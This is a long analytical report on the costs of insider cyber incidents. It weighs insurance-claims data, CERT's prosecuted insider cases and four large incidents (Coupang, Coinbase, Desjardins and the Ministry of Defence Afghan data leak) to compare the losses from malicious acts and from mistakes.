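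Across companies of all sizes, a mistake cost $123,000 on average and a malicious act cost $585,000, almost five times as much. Three claims, each costing $5 million or more, account for nearly all of that difference. Without them, the averages for the remaining 91 mistakes and 39 malicious acts are both about $70,000.

A typical claim for a malicious incident appears to cost about as much as one for a mistake, but at large companies malice may be more likely to cause a disastrous loss. The comparison of typical claims relies on averages because the medians for smaller companies are unknown.

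### One claim and two headlines

The 18 staff mistakes at large companies cost $5.1 million in total, and one of them cost $5.0 million. After allowing for rounding, the other 17 cost no more than about $171,000 together, or $10,000 each on average.

The median of the 18 claims is at most $19,000. It is the average of the ninth and tenth smallest claims, which are the two smallest of the nine claims ranked ninth to 17th. Even if those nine accounted for the entire $171,000, they would average $19,000, and the two smallest cannot average more than that.

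In 18 claims from large companies, employee errors cost an average of $284,000, more than three times the average at smaller companies. The median for the large companies was less than $19,000. Both figures are accurate, but the mean is at least 15 times the median, so citing only one would give a very different impression of what an error typically costs.

A single claim can also distort the trend. NetDiligence analyzes five years of claims at a time, so the $5.0 million mistake will eventually drop out of the study. If the other 17 claims stayed and no new ones were added, the average would fall by more than 95%, even if companies were no more careful than before.

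### Two figures for rogue employees

NetDiligence's report contains a second average for rogue employees at smaller companies. It is $2.3 million, 33 times the $71,000 in the table, and comes from a chart based on 51 claims rather than the table's 38. With the chart's figures, malice costs about 25 times as much as error at smaller companies too.

The chart implies a total of about $118 million, most of it from what NetDiligence calls an extreme outlier in 2022. But the table shows no rogue-employee claim above $403,000. NetDiligence also attributes the two largest claims at smaller companies to ransomware. Both incidents occurred in 2022, and each cost more than $100 million.

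The chart may show more claims than the table because it includes those in which a rogue employee was a secondary cause. The charts for staff mistakes and wire transfer fraud also include more claims than the tables do. If the charts do count secondary causes, a malicious employee may have played a part in one of the two huge ransomware attacks. The discrepancy could also come from a coding error, and NetDiligence does not explain it.

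The accompanying text gives 65 rogue-employee incidents for 2020 and 11 for 2024, but the chart shows only 51 for all five years. The table is safer for comparing costs because its counts, averages and totals agree with one another, though it may be missing the worst case.

### Employees whom outsiders deceive

The number of staff mistakes depends on how insurers classify fraud. In business email compromise, a criminal uses a hacked or imitated email account to mislead a company, often by sending an invoice with a false bank account number. The employee who pays it has made a mistake, but NetDiligence gives these claims their own category, as it does for wire transfer fraud, phishing and other deception. Counting all of these as staff mistakes would raise the number at smaller companies from 74 to 2,359, or from under 1% of claims to 26%. The average cost would rise to about $103,000, compared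 with $71,000 for rogue employees.

That count would be too broad, because a criminal can break into an email account without anyone making an obvious mistake. But 74 is probably too low. Michael Bruemmer of Experian, which helps businesses respond to breaches, argues in an essay in the NetDiligence report that many claims filed under ransomware or hacking began with an employee clicking a link or reusing a password. The number of claims coded as staff mistakes fell from 235 in 2018–2022 to 150 in 2019–2023 and 88 in 2020–2024. Changes in how insurers assign causes may explain some of that fall.

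The result looks different when deception counts as human error. Resilience, another insurer, which covers medium-sized and large companies, traced 85.3% of its cyber losses in the first half of 2026 to people who believed a fraudulent voice, message or request, up from 17.7% two years earlier, according to Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026). Resilience attributed none of the losses to attacks on AI systems or misuse of AI agents.

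These frauds are labelled human error in the headline, but criminals planned all of them. The 85.3% is a share of money lost, so a few very expensive frauds could account for much of the increase. The figure supports training staff to verify payment requests, but it can't be compared with the cost of misdirected emails or exposed databases.

### Why the averages are so unstable

A much larger set of claims shows how unevenly losses are distributed. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers 69,683 American claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025, which a group of insurers pooled through an organization called CyberAcuView. The study doesn't report insider incidents separately, but it gives the distribution of losses, which any comparison of losses from malice and error should take into account.

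The median loss was $83,000. One claim in ten exceeded $920,000, and one in forty exceeded $5 million. Verizon puts the mean at seven figures, at least 12 times the median, but withholds the exact amount so that AI language models do not spread it across social media.

Statisticians often describe such losses with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. Its mean equals the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms. Fitting this distribution to Verizon's median and top 10% gives a σ of about 1.9 and a mean of about $480,000. Using the top 2.5% instead gives a mean of about $740,000. Both means are below Verizon's seven-figure mean, so the most expensive claims are even larger than a log-normal distribution would predict. An average of 38 or 74 claims from such a distribution will depend largely on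 whether they include an extremely large loss.

The median loss also rises with company size, from about $38,000 at businesses with less than $25 million in revenue to $96,000 at those with $25 million to $250 million and $283,000 at larger ones. The companies NetDiligence classes as smaller range from less than $10,000 in revenue to almost $2 billion. If rogue employees and careless ones tend to work at companies of different sizes within that range, the averages of $71,000 and $84,000 partly reflect company size rather than what the employees did.

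### Breaches and losses in public records

Researchers without access to insurers' files have used court records, company filings and news reports, which commercial firms compile into databases. Sasha Romanosky's *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016) used one such database of about 12,000 incidents, few of which had a known cost. The average cost of a data breach was $5.87 million, but the median was $170,000. Romanosky concluded that a typical incident cost less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of the company's annual revenue, so companies might have little financial reason to spend much more on security.

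These overall costs combine insiders with outsiders, so we can't use them to tell whether malicious incidents cost more than mistakes. The gap between mean and median does appear here as well as in insurance data. Romanosky's median is twice as high as Verizon's, even though it comes from earlier years, when prices were lower. One likely reason is that small losses, such as spending $15,000 to deal with a misdirected spreadsheet, seldom lead to a lawsuit or a news story, and companies have no reason to publish them.

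*Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), by Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest, separates malicious breaches from negligent ones. Its malicious category includes outside hackers as well as insiders, so it is easy to misuse as evidence about employees. For example, a hacker who copied a retailer's entire customer database would make malicious breaches look larger even if no employee was involved. The study also measures the number of records exposed, not the money lost.

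An analysis of a decade of American breaches recorded by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that breach sizes followed a log-normal distribution and that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent. Some years looked alarming only because they happened to include a few enormous breaches.

The number of records exposed in an incident is a poor substitute for its total cost. NetDiligence finds that the two do not correlate well, and that claims with no exposed records cost about as much on average as claims with them.

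### What insurers do not see

Deductibles keep many small incidents out of claims data. Self-insured retentions averaged about $41,000 at the smaller companies in NetDiligence's data and $1.8 million at the large ones. If employees make 100 mistakes, of which 90 cost $5,000 each and ten cost $100,000 each, the average cost is $14,500. But if their companies have a $41,000 deductible and report only the mistakes the insurer will pay for, the insurer learns of only the ten larger ones and calculates an average of $100,000.

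Some companies report small incidents anyway, perhaps to get legal advice, which would explain why the NetDiligence study includes 17 low-cost mistakes at large companies. Verizon excludes claims for which the insurer neither paid anything nor set money aside, because those claims show only that the loss was below the deductible. Insurers had recorded no payout for 45% of the claims in Verizon's dataset, although some were still open.

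For large losses, insurers stop paying at the policy limit. Only about 0.7% of the claims in Verizon's study reached it, but policies also have lower limits for particular costs, such as extortion payments. When a loss exceeds any of these limits, the record shows the limit instead of the full loss.

Cyberwrite, which sells models of cyber risk, compared 26 documented incidents with Verizon's claims figures. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) reports full losses as high as 140 times the benchmark for the most expensive claims. The 26 cases are not a random sample, so they show that losses can far exceed what insurers record, but not that they usually do. The insurance broker Willis examined 5,500 claims and found that insurance adequately covers more than 95% of the average data breach loss (Insurance Journal, 2026). Both findings can be right, because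 Willis's figure is an average and Cyberwrite's describes extreme cases, though each finding also suits the business of the company that published it.

Theft of money by employees is often missing for a different reason. Companies usually insure against it with a crime policy or a fidelity bond rather than a cyber policy. If a bookkeeper uses the accounting system to send $300,000 to a personal account, the employer may recover the money under its crime policy. NetDiligence accepts only losses that a cyber or privacy policy covers, so its study would not include the theft.

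Stolen trade secrets are even harder to count. A cyber policy may pay for lawyers and investigators after an engineer takes a design to a competitor, but policies commonly exclude the value of the design itself, which is hard to calculate. Among almost 9,000 claims at smaller companies, NetDiligence lists seven that involved trade secrets, averaging $931,000, and six that involved other intellectual property, averaging $4.5 million. Claims coded as rogue employees cannot account for most of that money, because none of them exceeded $403,000.

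The studies also cover only part of the insurance market. American insurers reported 56,323 cyber claims in 2025, up 20% from 2024, according to *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). That implies about 47,000 claims in 2024. NetDiligence has collected 1,691 claims for incidents in 2024, roughly 4% of that total, although it will collect more.

Insider claims are too rare for even a large insurer to learn much from its own files. Coalition, which has more than 100,000 policyholders, had a claims rate of 1.54% in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). If insiders caused 1.5% of those claims, the same share as in the NetDiligence study, Coalition would receive a little over 20 insider claims a year for every 100,000 policyholders, most of them for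 mistakes.

Deductibles mostly exclude cheap incidents from the claims, and official notifications suggest that most cheap incidents are mistakes, so the recorded average for mistakes is probably too high. The claims also omit some of the most expensive malicious acts, because crime policies cover them or because they involve trade secrets that were never priced, so the recorded average for malicious acts is probably too low. Malicious acts by insiders therefore probably cost more than mistakes on average, even at smaller companies, where the recorded averages are nearly equal. The claims cannot reliably show how much more.

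## Investigated cases of fraud, sabotage and theft by insiders

In one set of prosecuted cases, insiders defrauded American financial organizations for an average of almost 32 months before anyone noticed, and few of them needed technical skill. CERT, the research program at Carnegie Mellon University that reported this finding, has collected more than 3,000 insider cases, mostly from court records. These records give details that insurance claims and breach counts leave out, such as the insider's job, method and motive. But the collection includes only insiders who were caught and, in most cases, taken to court, so it is of little use for estimating how often insiders do harm.

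### How CERT collects cases

The collection began in 2002, according to *Insider Threat Study*, CERT's report on fraud in American finance (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012). That year, CERT's security specialists and behavioral psychologists from the U.S. Secret Service, which investigates financial crime, gathered about 150 cases from banking and other critical industries. The collection had passed 700 cases by 2012. It held more than 3,000 by 2021, according to Gardner and colleagues.

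Most cases come from court documents, Justice Department press releases and news reports. For some studies, researchers also read Secret Service files and interviewed investigators. CERT's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure* states that an American court found the insider guilty in each of the first 700 or so cases. The larger collection also includes people found liable in civil suits.

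Trained coders enter each case using a codebook with hundreds of variables about the organization, the insider and the incident. For example, they record the insider's job title, motive and conflicts with colleagues, the accounts the insider used, and how the employer found out. A second coder checks the entry against the original documents. The database flags blank fields, which the coder must fill in or mark as unknown. This process makes the coding consistent, but it can't supply details missing from the court files.

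CERT sorts malicious cases mainly by the insider's aim. Fraud means using computer systems to change data for personal gain, or stealing information for an identity crime. Sabotage is meant to harm the organization or a person. Theft of intellectual property means taking proprietary information. A clerk who sells customers' card numbers therefore commits fraud, while a salesperson who takes a customer list to a rival steals intellectual property. In 2012, the database held 145 cases of sabotage and 98 of intellectual property theft.

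Gardner and colleagues add categories for misuse of access, espionage, workplace violence and unintentional incidents. But mistakes such as sending an email to the wrong address seldom reach court, so the collection can't be used to compare malicious incidents with unintentional ones.

### Fraud in American finance

Cummings and colleagues studied 80 frauds committed since 2005, 67 by insiders and 13 by outsiders. Most of the victims were banks, credit unions, insurers and similar firms. The researchers picked Secret Service cases that involved information technology and had enough detail about the insider's behavior and methods. They left out cases in which tellers simply took money from a cash drawer. All but one of the 67 insiders were found guilty or pleaded guilty.

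On average, the insiders had worked for the organization for more than five years before they began stealing. The organization then took almost 32 months to discover the fraud and nearly five more to contact the police. That is far longer than the 260 days IBM gives for finding and containing a breach by a malicious insider. A fraud can consist of many thefts that each look like ordinary business. One accountant put a fake employee on the payroll of a staffing agency and paid herself more than $100,000 over six years. The agency's owner noticed the missing money only when she was preparing to buy a house.

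The 32-month figure is an average for the 47 cases with known dates, and a typical fraud was probably shorter. Elsewhere in the study, the average is 33 months for frauds by managers and 18 for frauds by other employees, which would put the overall average at about 26 months, not 32. The median was six months for frauds involving customers' personal information and 19 months for the rest, although both figures include some frauds by outsiders.

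In 57 of the 80 cases (71%), the offenders misused authorized access or got around a procedure by nontechnical means, such as hand-delivering altered bank statements. Only six cases involved people in technical jobs, three at help desks and three in programming. One of the six, a lead developer at a credit card company, guessed a colleague's password and altered the rewards software so that corporate spending earned points for his own accounts. He turned the points into about $300,000.

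Audits uncovered 41% of the frauds whose method of detection was known. Customer complaints, colleagues' suspicions and other non-technical means uncovered 39%, and fraud-monitoring software only 6%. None of the employees who spotted a fraud worked in IT. Cummings and colleagues point out that the software may have stopped other frauds before they caused a loss. Those frauds would never have reached the Secret Service, so the 6% may understate how useful the software was.

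In 85% of the 23 banking and finance incidents in CERT's 2004 study, someone other than the insider knew what the insider was doing before or during the act.

### Seniority, privilege and time

The researchers knew the job level of 61 insiders, and 31 of them were managers. The median loss was $200,106 for managers and $112,188 for other employees. The means are much further apart, at $1.5 million and $288,000, mainly because one manager's fraud cost $28 million. Without it, the managers' mean would be about $620,000. (The study's executive summary calls the two medians averages, so anyone quoting it will understate the managers' average by a factor of seven.)

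Managers appear to have caused larger losses mostly because their frauds lasted longer. Dividing each group's median loss by its average duration gives roughly $6,000 a month for both managers and other employees. Using mean losses, and excluding the $28 million fraud, gives about $19,000 a month for managers and $16,000 for other employees. These rates are crude, since they divide one group figure by another. Fewer people check a manager's work, and some employers in the study let managers break rules that would have exposed them.

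A fraud's duration alone predicts its cost less well than the study implies with its headline finding that "low and slow" criminals did more damage. Frauds that lasted at least 32 months cost an average of $479,000, and shorter ones averaged $382,750. The longer frauds cost only 25% more, although the two groups differed far more in duration, and Cummings and colleagues acknowledge no definitive correlation. Neither average can include the $28 million fraud, which alone would raise the average of 40 cases to $700,000. Slow thieves took less each month, perhaps because anyone who takes large sums gets caught sooner.

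The study also breaks down losses by occupation for most of the employees who were not managers.

| Occupation | Insiders | Average duration | Average loss | Average loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 6 | 41 months | $472,096 | $11,627 |
| Customer service | 14 | 10 months | $191,338 | $18,350 |
| Technical | 4 | 26 months | $104,430 | $4,041 |
| Analysis | 3 | 20 months | $54,785 | $2,785 |

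Accountants caused the largest losses in the table, and technical staff caused fairly small ones despite their greater access to systems. This makes sense for fraud, where authority over payments is more useful than control of a server. But the groups are so small that a single case can account for most of a group's losses. A ring of call-center employees cost one company more than $2.2 million. If CERT classed that case under customer service, as seems likely, it accounts for over 80% of that group's losses, and the other 13 insiders caused an average loss of less than $37,000 each.

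The table also omits three employees whose jobs fit none of the groups. If the researchers knew the loss in every case, those three together caused losses of about $2.5 million, which is more per person than the accountants caused. A few more cases could easily change the ranking of occupations.

### Sabotage around dismissal

Technical privilege matters much more in sabotage. CERT's typical saboteur is a system administrator, database administrator or programmer who wants revenge for a demotion, a missed bonus or another perceived injustice. Most prepare the attack before they leave, often by creating a secret account or planting malicious code, and the damage comes after they have gone. Canceling the person's own login on the last day does not disable the secret account or the code. In one case in the 2012 study, a programmer who had just lost her job talked someone into reactivating her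 remote access.

A saboteur can also do as much damage in moments as a fraudster does in years. The *Insider Threat Study* by the U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center describes a logic bomb (malicious code set to run at a certain time or after a certain event) that deleted 10 billion files from more than 1,300 servers at an international financial services company in March 2002. Repairs cost about $3 million, 15 times the median loss from a manager's fraud.

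Altering critical data was the most common method of sabotage that Gardner and colleagues list, with 135 incidents, followed by deleting it, with 91. Administrators and programmers may already have the access they need to do either.

CERT's data on motive are less complete than its description of a vengeful employee suggests. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers about 1,100 insiders. Only 51 of them showed signs of disgruntlement, and 34 of those 51 committed sabotage. CERT had collected 145 sabotage cases by 2012, so if the later set included about as many, coders recorded disgruntlement for fewer than a quarter of the saboteurs. The most likely reason is that court papers often don't describe how an employee felt about the job.

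### Theft by departing employees

Scientists, engineers, programmers and salespeople commit most of the intellectual property thefts in CERT's collection. They usually take material they worked on, and most take it around when they announce their resignation. Some want it for a new job or their own business, and others give it to a foreign company or government. Because many copy the files during working hours, with access they need for their jobs, a resignation is often a better warning sign than the download.

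Carnegie Mellon University describes a research scientist who downloaded 38,000 documents containing trade secrets worth $400 million before joining a competitor. In another case, an engineer on medical leave met foreign companies, returned to collect more documents and tried to fly abroad with trade secrets worth $600 million. Officers found the trade secrets in a random search at the airport.

These sums are the value of the information, and the loss may be much smaller. A company that still has its designs can keep using them, and the arrest at the airport may have prevented most of the harm. Comparing the $600 million with money missing from a bank account would greatly exaggerate the cost of theft relative to fraud.

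Most such thefts probably never become court cases. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) repeats an estimate by the monitoring company DTEX that 15% of departing employees take sensitive intellectual property. At that rate, 1,000 departures would produce 150 thefts, more than the 98 in CERT's entire database in 2012. DTEX has an interest in a high figure and may count files that a court would not consider trade secrets. But even if only one in ten of those thefts were serious, about 6,500 departures would be enough to match CERT's total.

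### Cases that never reach a court

Employers have good reasons to deal with insiders themselves. Cummings and colleagues say that prosecuting is difficult, pursuing small sums is expensive, sentences are often mild, and the organization's image suffers. Employers are more likely to involve the police when the loss is large, they have a real chance of recovering the money, or they need someone with the power to search and arrest.

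By a rough comparison, few insider incidents end up in CERT's collection. Even at 34%, the lowest rate in the U.S. State of Cybercrime Survey, 170 of every 500 organizations would have an insider incident. CERT collected an average of about 150 cases a year from the whole country over its first two decades. Some of the incidents in the survey were presumably mistakes, and CERT does not collect every prosecution, but neither is likely to explain so large a gap.

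Selective reporting can distort which employees appear to commit the most fraud. Suppose clerks commit 900 frauds and managers commit 100. If employers report 5% of the clerks' frauds to the police and 45% of the managers', because managers steal larger amounts, investigators will have 45 cases of each. Managers will make up half of the cases but will have committed a tenth of the frauds. Managers could instead be underrepresented if companies report them less often because a dishonest vice president is more embarrassing than a dishonest teller.

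CERT's results vary with the choice of cases. About half of the insiders in the 2012 study were managers, and only four of the frauds involved more than one insider. In CERT's wider database at the time, most fraudsters were not managers, and nearly half of the frauds and intellectual property thefts involved collusion with a colleague. The same program coded both sets, so the difference more likely comes from which cases they included than from the coding.

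Since 2024, the main change has been in how organizations can record cases. The Software Engineering Institute's *Getting the Most Out of Your Insider Risk Data with IIDES* (2025) introduces the Insider Incident Data Expression Standard (IIDES), a common format for insider incidents. Organizations can use it to remove identifying details from their cases and share the cases, according to GovEvents' *New Data Exchange Standard Eases Insider Incident Data Collection*. The nonprofit research organization MITRE (2026) is also preparing a framework based on cases from industry.

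Shared files could reveal incidents that employers settled privately, including small ones. But companies would share their files voluntarily, and those with embarrassing records have little reason to do so. CERT's latest detailed fraud figures are from 2012, and the cases behind them predate many of the payment systems and monitoring tools that banks use now.

### No comparison with honest employees

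Women committed 44 of the 67 insider frauds in the 2012 study. Cummings and colleagues warn against concluding that women are more likely to steal, because the figure may reflect who held those jobs. The same caution applies to every other trait in the collection, including access. If managers make up 20% of the workforce and commit 51% of the frauds, a manager is about four times as likely as another employee to commit one, but if they make up half of the workforce, the risk is about the same for both. The study does not give managers' share of the workforce, so their relative risk can't be calculated from it.

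Data on warning signs have the same problem. In the cases that Gardner and colleagues analyze, the most common sources of stress are termination (375 incidents) and resignation (245). But nobody counted the people who lost their jobs and left without causing an incident. Suppose a company has 500 disgruntled employees, and its only two saboteurs are among them. Disgruntlement would then appear in every sabotage case, even though 99.6% of the disgruntled employees sabotaged nothing.

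An employer can use CERT's cases to work out what a dishonest administrator or accountant might do, and how long the employer might take to notice. The cases can't show whether giving an employee more access makes that employee more likely to cause harm, because everyone in the malicious cases had already caused harm.

Experiments can provide the missing comparison with honest employees, but they are less realistic. Cummings and colleagues describe one where MITRE employees volunteered to look for similar information, some playing malicious insiders and others playing honest ones. The two groups searched in somewhat different ways, which might help security staff tell them apart. Because the researchers assigned the motives, the experiment could not measure how many real employees would turn against their employer.

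## Four very large insider incidents

Four very large insider incidents have documented costs of between about $80 million and $1.5 billion each, compared with the Ponemon Institute's average of about $766,000. Three of them were malicious. A former employee got into customer accounts at Coupang, a Korean online retailer. Criminals bribed support staff at Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange. An employee of Desjardins, a Canadian financial cooperative, copied customers' files. The fourth, probably the second most expensive, was an official's mistake at Britain's Ministry of Defence. These four are deliberately chosen extremes, so they cannot show how often such losses happen or whether malice causes more of them than error.

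### A former developer at Coupang

In November 2025, Coupang reported that someone had gained access to the personal data of tens of millions of customers in South Korea. Its chief executive told lawmakers that a former "developer working on the authentication system" was involved (Fortune, 2025). That system checks whether users are who they claim to be. Officials said the breach lasted five months, and South Korea's president called it "truly astonishing" that Coupang had failed to notice.

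A developer of a login system may need access to the parts that protect every account, which helps explain how one person could reach so many customers. The Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's privacy regulator, blamed "poor management of authentication signing keys and lax access controls", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *S Korea hits Coupang with record fine over e-commerce data leak*. Systems use signing keys to certify that a user has logged in. Closing a departing developer's account doesn't change those keys, so the employer has to replace them separately.

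Coupang told American regulators that the former employee accessed about 33 million accounts but saved limited data from only about 3,000. Lee (2026), in *Coupang pledges legal action against record $409 mil. fine*, reports that a government-led investigation later put the number of affected users at 37.5 million. The two larger figures include everyone whose data the former employee could see, while the 3,000 figure includes only those whose data the employee kept. Verizon's definition of a breach covers all 37.5 million.

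The figure of 3,000 is a better guide to any later harm, but it is less certain because it depends partly on devices that the former employee handed over. Coupang's annual report, which appears in Board Cybersecurity's *Coupang, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026), refers to "all known devices", and there could have been others. The data included names, phone numbers and delivery details but no passwords or payment cards, and Coupang reports no confirmed misuse, according to MarketBeat's *Coupang Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*.

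Most of the cost is compensation that Coupang chose to offer. It announced vouchers worth about $1.2 billion, or roughly $36 for each of the 33 million accounts. The vouchers will probably cost Coupang less than their face value, because customers can spend them only at Coupang, some customers will never use them, and the goods cost the company less than their shelf price.

In June 2026, the commission fined Coupang 624.7 billion won ($409 million). By Lee's breakdown, 423.6 billion won (about $277 million) was for the breach, and the rest was for other violations, including collecting users' online activity records without authorization. Headlines attributed the whole fine to the breach. In November 2026, the Seoul Administrative Court rejected a suit against the breach fine. The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026) describes it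 as an injunction suit, so this ruling may not be the last.

The law in force at the time capped the fine at 3% of annual sales. Coupang's sales averaged about 36 trillion won a year, so it could be fined at most about 1.1 trillion won. An amendment due to take effect in September 2026 raises the cap to 10% for large breaches, which would have allowed a fine of up to 3.6 trillion won (about $2.4 billion) for the same conduct.

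Coupang's vouchers, at face value, and its fine for the breach add up to about $1.5 billion. That total excludes lost sales, legal fees and any payments to shareholders, who have sued the company and its executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coupang Executives Hit With Investor Suit Over Record Data Leak* (2026). Verizon would not count the incident as an insider breach, because it classes former employees as outsiders.

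### Bribed support agents at Coinbase

Criminals bribed some of Coinbase's customer support agents outside the United States to copy data from their support tools. The agents had ordinary access for their job, since answering a customer's question usually means opening that customer's file. The criminals planned to contact customers, pretend to be Coinbase and persuade them to hand over their cryptocurrency.

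Coinbase's executives learned of the theft on May 11, 2025, when the criminals contacted the company, according to Security Boulevard's *Coinbase Says Breach May Cost $400 Million, Issues $20 Million Bounty* (2025). The criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. By late December, Coinbase's chief executive had announced that police in India had arrested a former support agent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

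The theft affected less than 1% of the customers who make a transaction in a given month, according to Claims Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker* (2025). Coinbase still expected to spend between $180 million and $400 million on repairs and voluntary reimbursements. It published that range on May 15, four days after the criminals made contact, and warned that further losses, legal claims or recovered money could change it. Headlines that put the cost at $400 million use the top of this preliminary range. The reward is separate, and Coinbase would pay it only if someone earned it.

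Coinbase promised to repay in full anyone who lost money, which moved the customers' losses onto its own books. If it had refused, its costs would have been lower, but the criminals would have stolen the same amount. A company's reported cost can therefore rise because it repays its customers.

### An employee and his colleagues at Desjardins

A marketing employee at Desjardins copied customers' data for at least 26 months, from March 2017 to May 2019. The breach affected close to 9.7 million people, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Desjardins’ compliance with PIPEDA following a breach of personal information* (2020). Depending on the customer, the data included birth dates, social insurance numbers, addresses and transaction histories.

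Desjardins kept this data in two large databases, and the employee was not authorized to see the personal information in the banking one. Some of his colleagues were, and they copied files from both databases into shared folders that everyone in the marketing department could open. At least one of them did this every month from January 2016 to June 2018, and several employees knew about it. Desjardins had a restricted folder for confidential files, but its systems did not require employees to use it. The employee collected his colleagues' copies and moved them to portable storage.

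The colleagues' shortcuts look like convenience misuse. A breach count that allows only one cause per incident would classify the Desjardins breach as malicious and omit the colleagues' rule-breaking, which gave the thief much of the data he took.

Desjardins had done much of what employers usually do to make sure they can trust their employees. It screened the employee before hiring him and found nothing of concern. He signed a confidentiality agreement, and every year he confirmed that he would follow the code of conduct. Desjardins considered him a skilled, high-performing employee on whom many colleagues relied. The company learned of the theft from police in Laval, near Montreal, who found evidence of it during a separate investigation.

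Desjardins put the cost at C$108 million, or about US$80 million, according to a Global News headline. The figure was already public when the commissioner reported in December 2020, so it excludes any later legal settlements. Desjardins gave affected customers five years of credit monitoring. It also offered some help with no end date, such as reimbursing members for unauthorized transactions and paying up to C$50,000 per case toward the cost of recovering a stolen identity.

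The harm to customers could outlast all these payments, because a stolen birth date or social insurance number stays useful to a fraudster for decades. The harm also bears little relation to the price of the data. One buyer allegedly admitted paying C$40,000 for lists of members, less than 0.05% of what the breach cost Desjardins.

### A spreadsheet at the Ministry of Defence

On February 22, 2022, a British defense official emailed a trusted contact outside the government a spreadsheet about Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. Many of them feared the Taliban because they had worked with British forces. Britain no longer had staff in Afghanistan, and the defense ministry thought it needed outside help to check who was eligible.

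The spreadsheet appeared to cover about 150 applicants, according to AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), a summary of an inquiry by Parliament's Defence Committee. It also held hidden data that the official did not know about. *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), by the National Audit Office, the government's spending watchdog, puts the total at 33,345 lines covering 18,700 applicants and some of their relatives. The ministry learned of the leak 18 months later, in August 2023, after someone posted the details of ten people on Facebook.

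The government then obtained a court order that banned reporting of both the leak and the order itself. While the order was in force, the government set up a secret scheme to resettle the people it considered most at risk. The public learned of all this in July 2025.

The ministry estimates that the scheme will cost about £850 million (roughly $1.1 billion), and that the government had spent about £400 million of that by July 2025. It can only estimate the past spending because it did not record the scheme's costs separately. It told the National Audit Office that separate records would have breached the secrecy order. The auditors said they had not received enough evidence to be confident in either figure.

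More recent data point to a lower total. In 2025, the ministry expected to resettle 7,355 people because of the leak. It has since cut that figure to 4,926, mainly because many of the others turned out to qualify under an existing scheme, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Afghan resettlement schemes* (2026). The government will still pay to resettle those people, but it would presumably have had to do so even without the leak. At the ministry's estimate of £128,000 per person, resettling 4,926 people would cost about £630 million.

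The £128,000 figure is rough because the ministry included costs from 2023–24 onward but only people due to arrive from 2025–26. However, the estimated cost of all the Afghan schemes together, £5.7 billion for about 47,000 people, gives a similar figure of about £120,000 each. Giving that £5.7 billion as the cost of the leak overstates it by a factor of at least six.

Other costs have been small so far. Lawyers had billed the ministry £2.5 million by August 2025, and the data protection regulator did not fine it for this leak. Compensation is the main unknown. The law firm Leigh Day was still pursuing claims in July 2026 (Leigh Day, *Defence Committee report exposes failures by Ministry of Defence*, 2026). After a smaller leak in 2021, the ministry agreed to pay up to £4,000 to each person affected. Paying £4,000 to each of the 18,700 applicants would add about £75 million. The total could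 be higher, because courts could award more for a greater danger and relatives may also have claims.

The £850 million is the cost of a precaution, and the harm it was meant to prevent is much harder to measure. An independent review for the ministry concluded in 2025 that the leak had probably added little to the danger these people already faced. The Defence Committee considered the review fair but did not treat it as conclusive, and Forces News reports that academic research has linked the leak to 49 deaths. It is difficult to attribute a killing to the leaked spreadsheet when the victim was already a target. The spending also did little for most of the 18,700 applicants whose names leaked, because Britain had turned down 13,958 of them by July 2025.

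### Whether intent or reach explains the losses

The table converts the costs to US dollars at approximate exchange rates. It uses the ministry's original estimate for the Afghan leak.

| Incident | Intent | People whose data leaked | Cost to the organization | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupang | Malicious | 37.5 million | about $1.5 billion, mostly vouchers at face value | $39 |
| Ministry of Defence | Mistake | 18,700 applicants | about $1.1 billion, estimated | about $60,000 |
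| Coinbase | Malicious | under 1% of monthly customers | $180 million to $400 million, first estimate | – |
| Desjardins | Malicious | 9.7 million | about $80 million, before later costs | $8 |

Intent does not predict the size of the loss in these four incidents. The most expensive malicious incident cost almost 20 times as much as the cheapest, and the Afghan leak, which was a mistake, falls between them even at the lower estimate of £630 million. In Australian breach notifications, the average malicious act affects about five times as many people as the average error. Malice may well do more damage in ordinary cases, but the Afghan leak shows that an error can cause a loss as large as those from major malicious incidents.

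The number of people affected is not a good predictor of cost either, and it mattered less than what someone could do with the data. The Afghan file covered about one applicant for every 2,000 Coupang users, but the incident cost over a thousand times as much per person. A stranger who learns a shopper's address can send junk mail or attempt a fraud, but the government feared that the Taliban would use the Afghan file to find and kill people.

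The amount of harm each person's access made possible explains the losses better than intent does. The best evidence comes from imagining each incident with the same intent but less access. If the spreadsheet had contained only the 150 or so applicants whose details the official meant to share, sending it would have been routine work. If the thief's colleagues at Desjardins had kept the confidential banking data in the restricted folder, the thief could not have obtained it. Desjardins also kept 3.9 million inactive files, some decades old. Deleting them on time could have reduced the number of victims by up to 40%, if each file belonged to a different person.

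An insider's reach limits how much an incident can cost, but much of the actual cost depends on how the organization responds. Vouchers account for about four-fifths of Coupang's total. Coinbase volunteered to reimburse its customers, and British ministers decided whom to resettle. Two companies could suffer identical thefts and report very different costs if one gave its customers vouchers and the other only sent a letter of apology.

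### The controls that were missing

All four organizations let people take far more data than their work required. Coupang's regulator found weak control of keys and access. At Desjardins, nothing stopped staff from moving confidential files to an open folder, or from there to a portable drive. The company's analysts had warned of a high risk of data loss through USB devices, and Desjardins was still installing the software to prevent such losses. Staff examined activity logs only after someone reported an incident.

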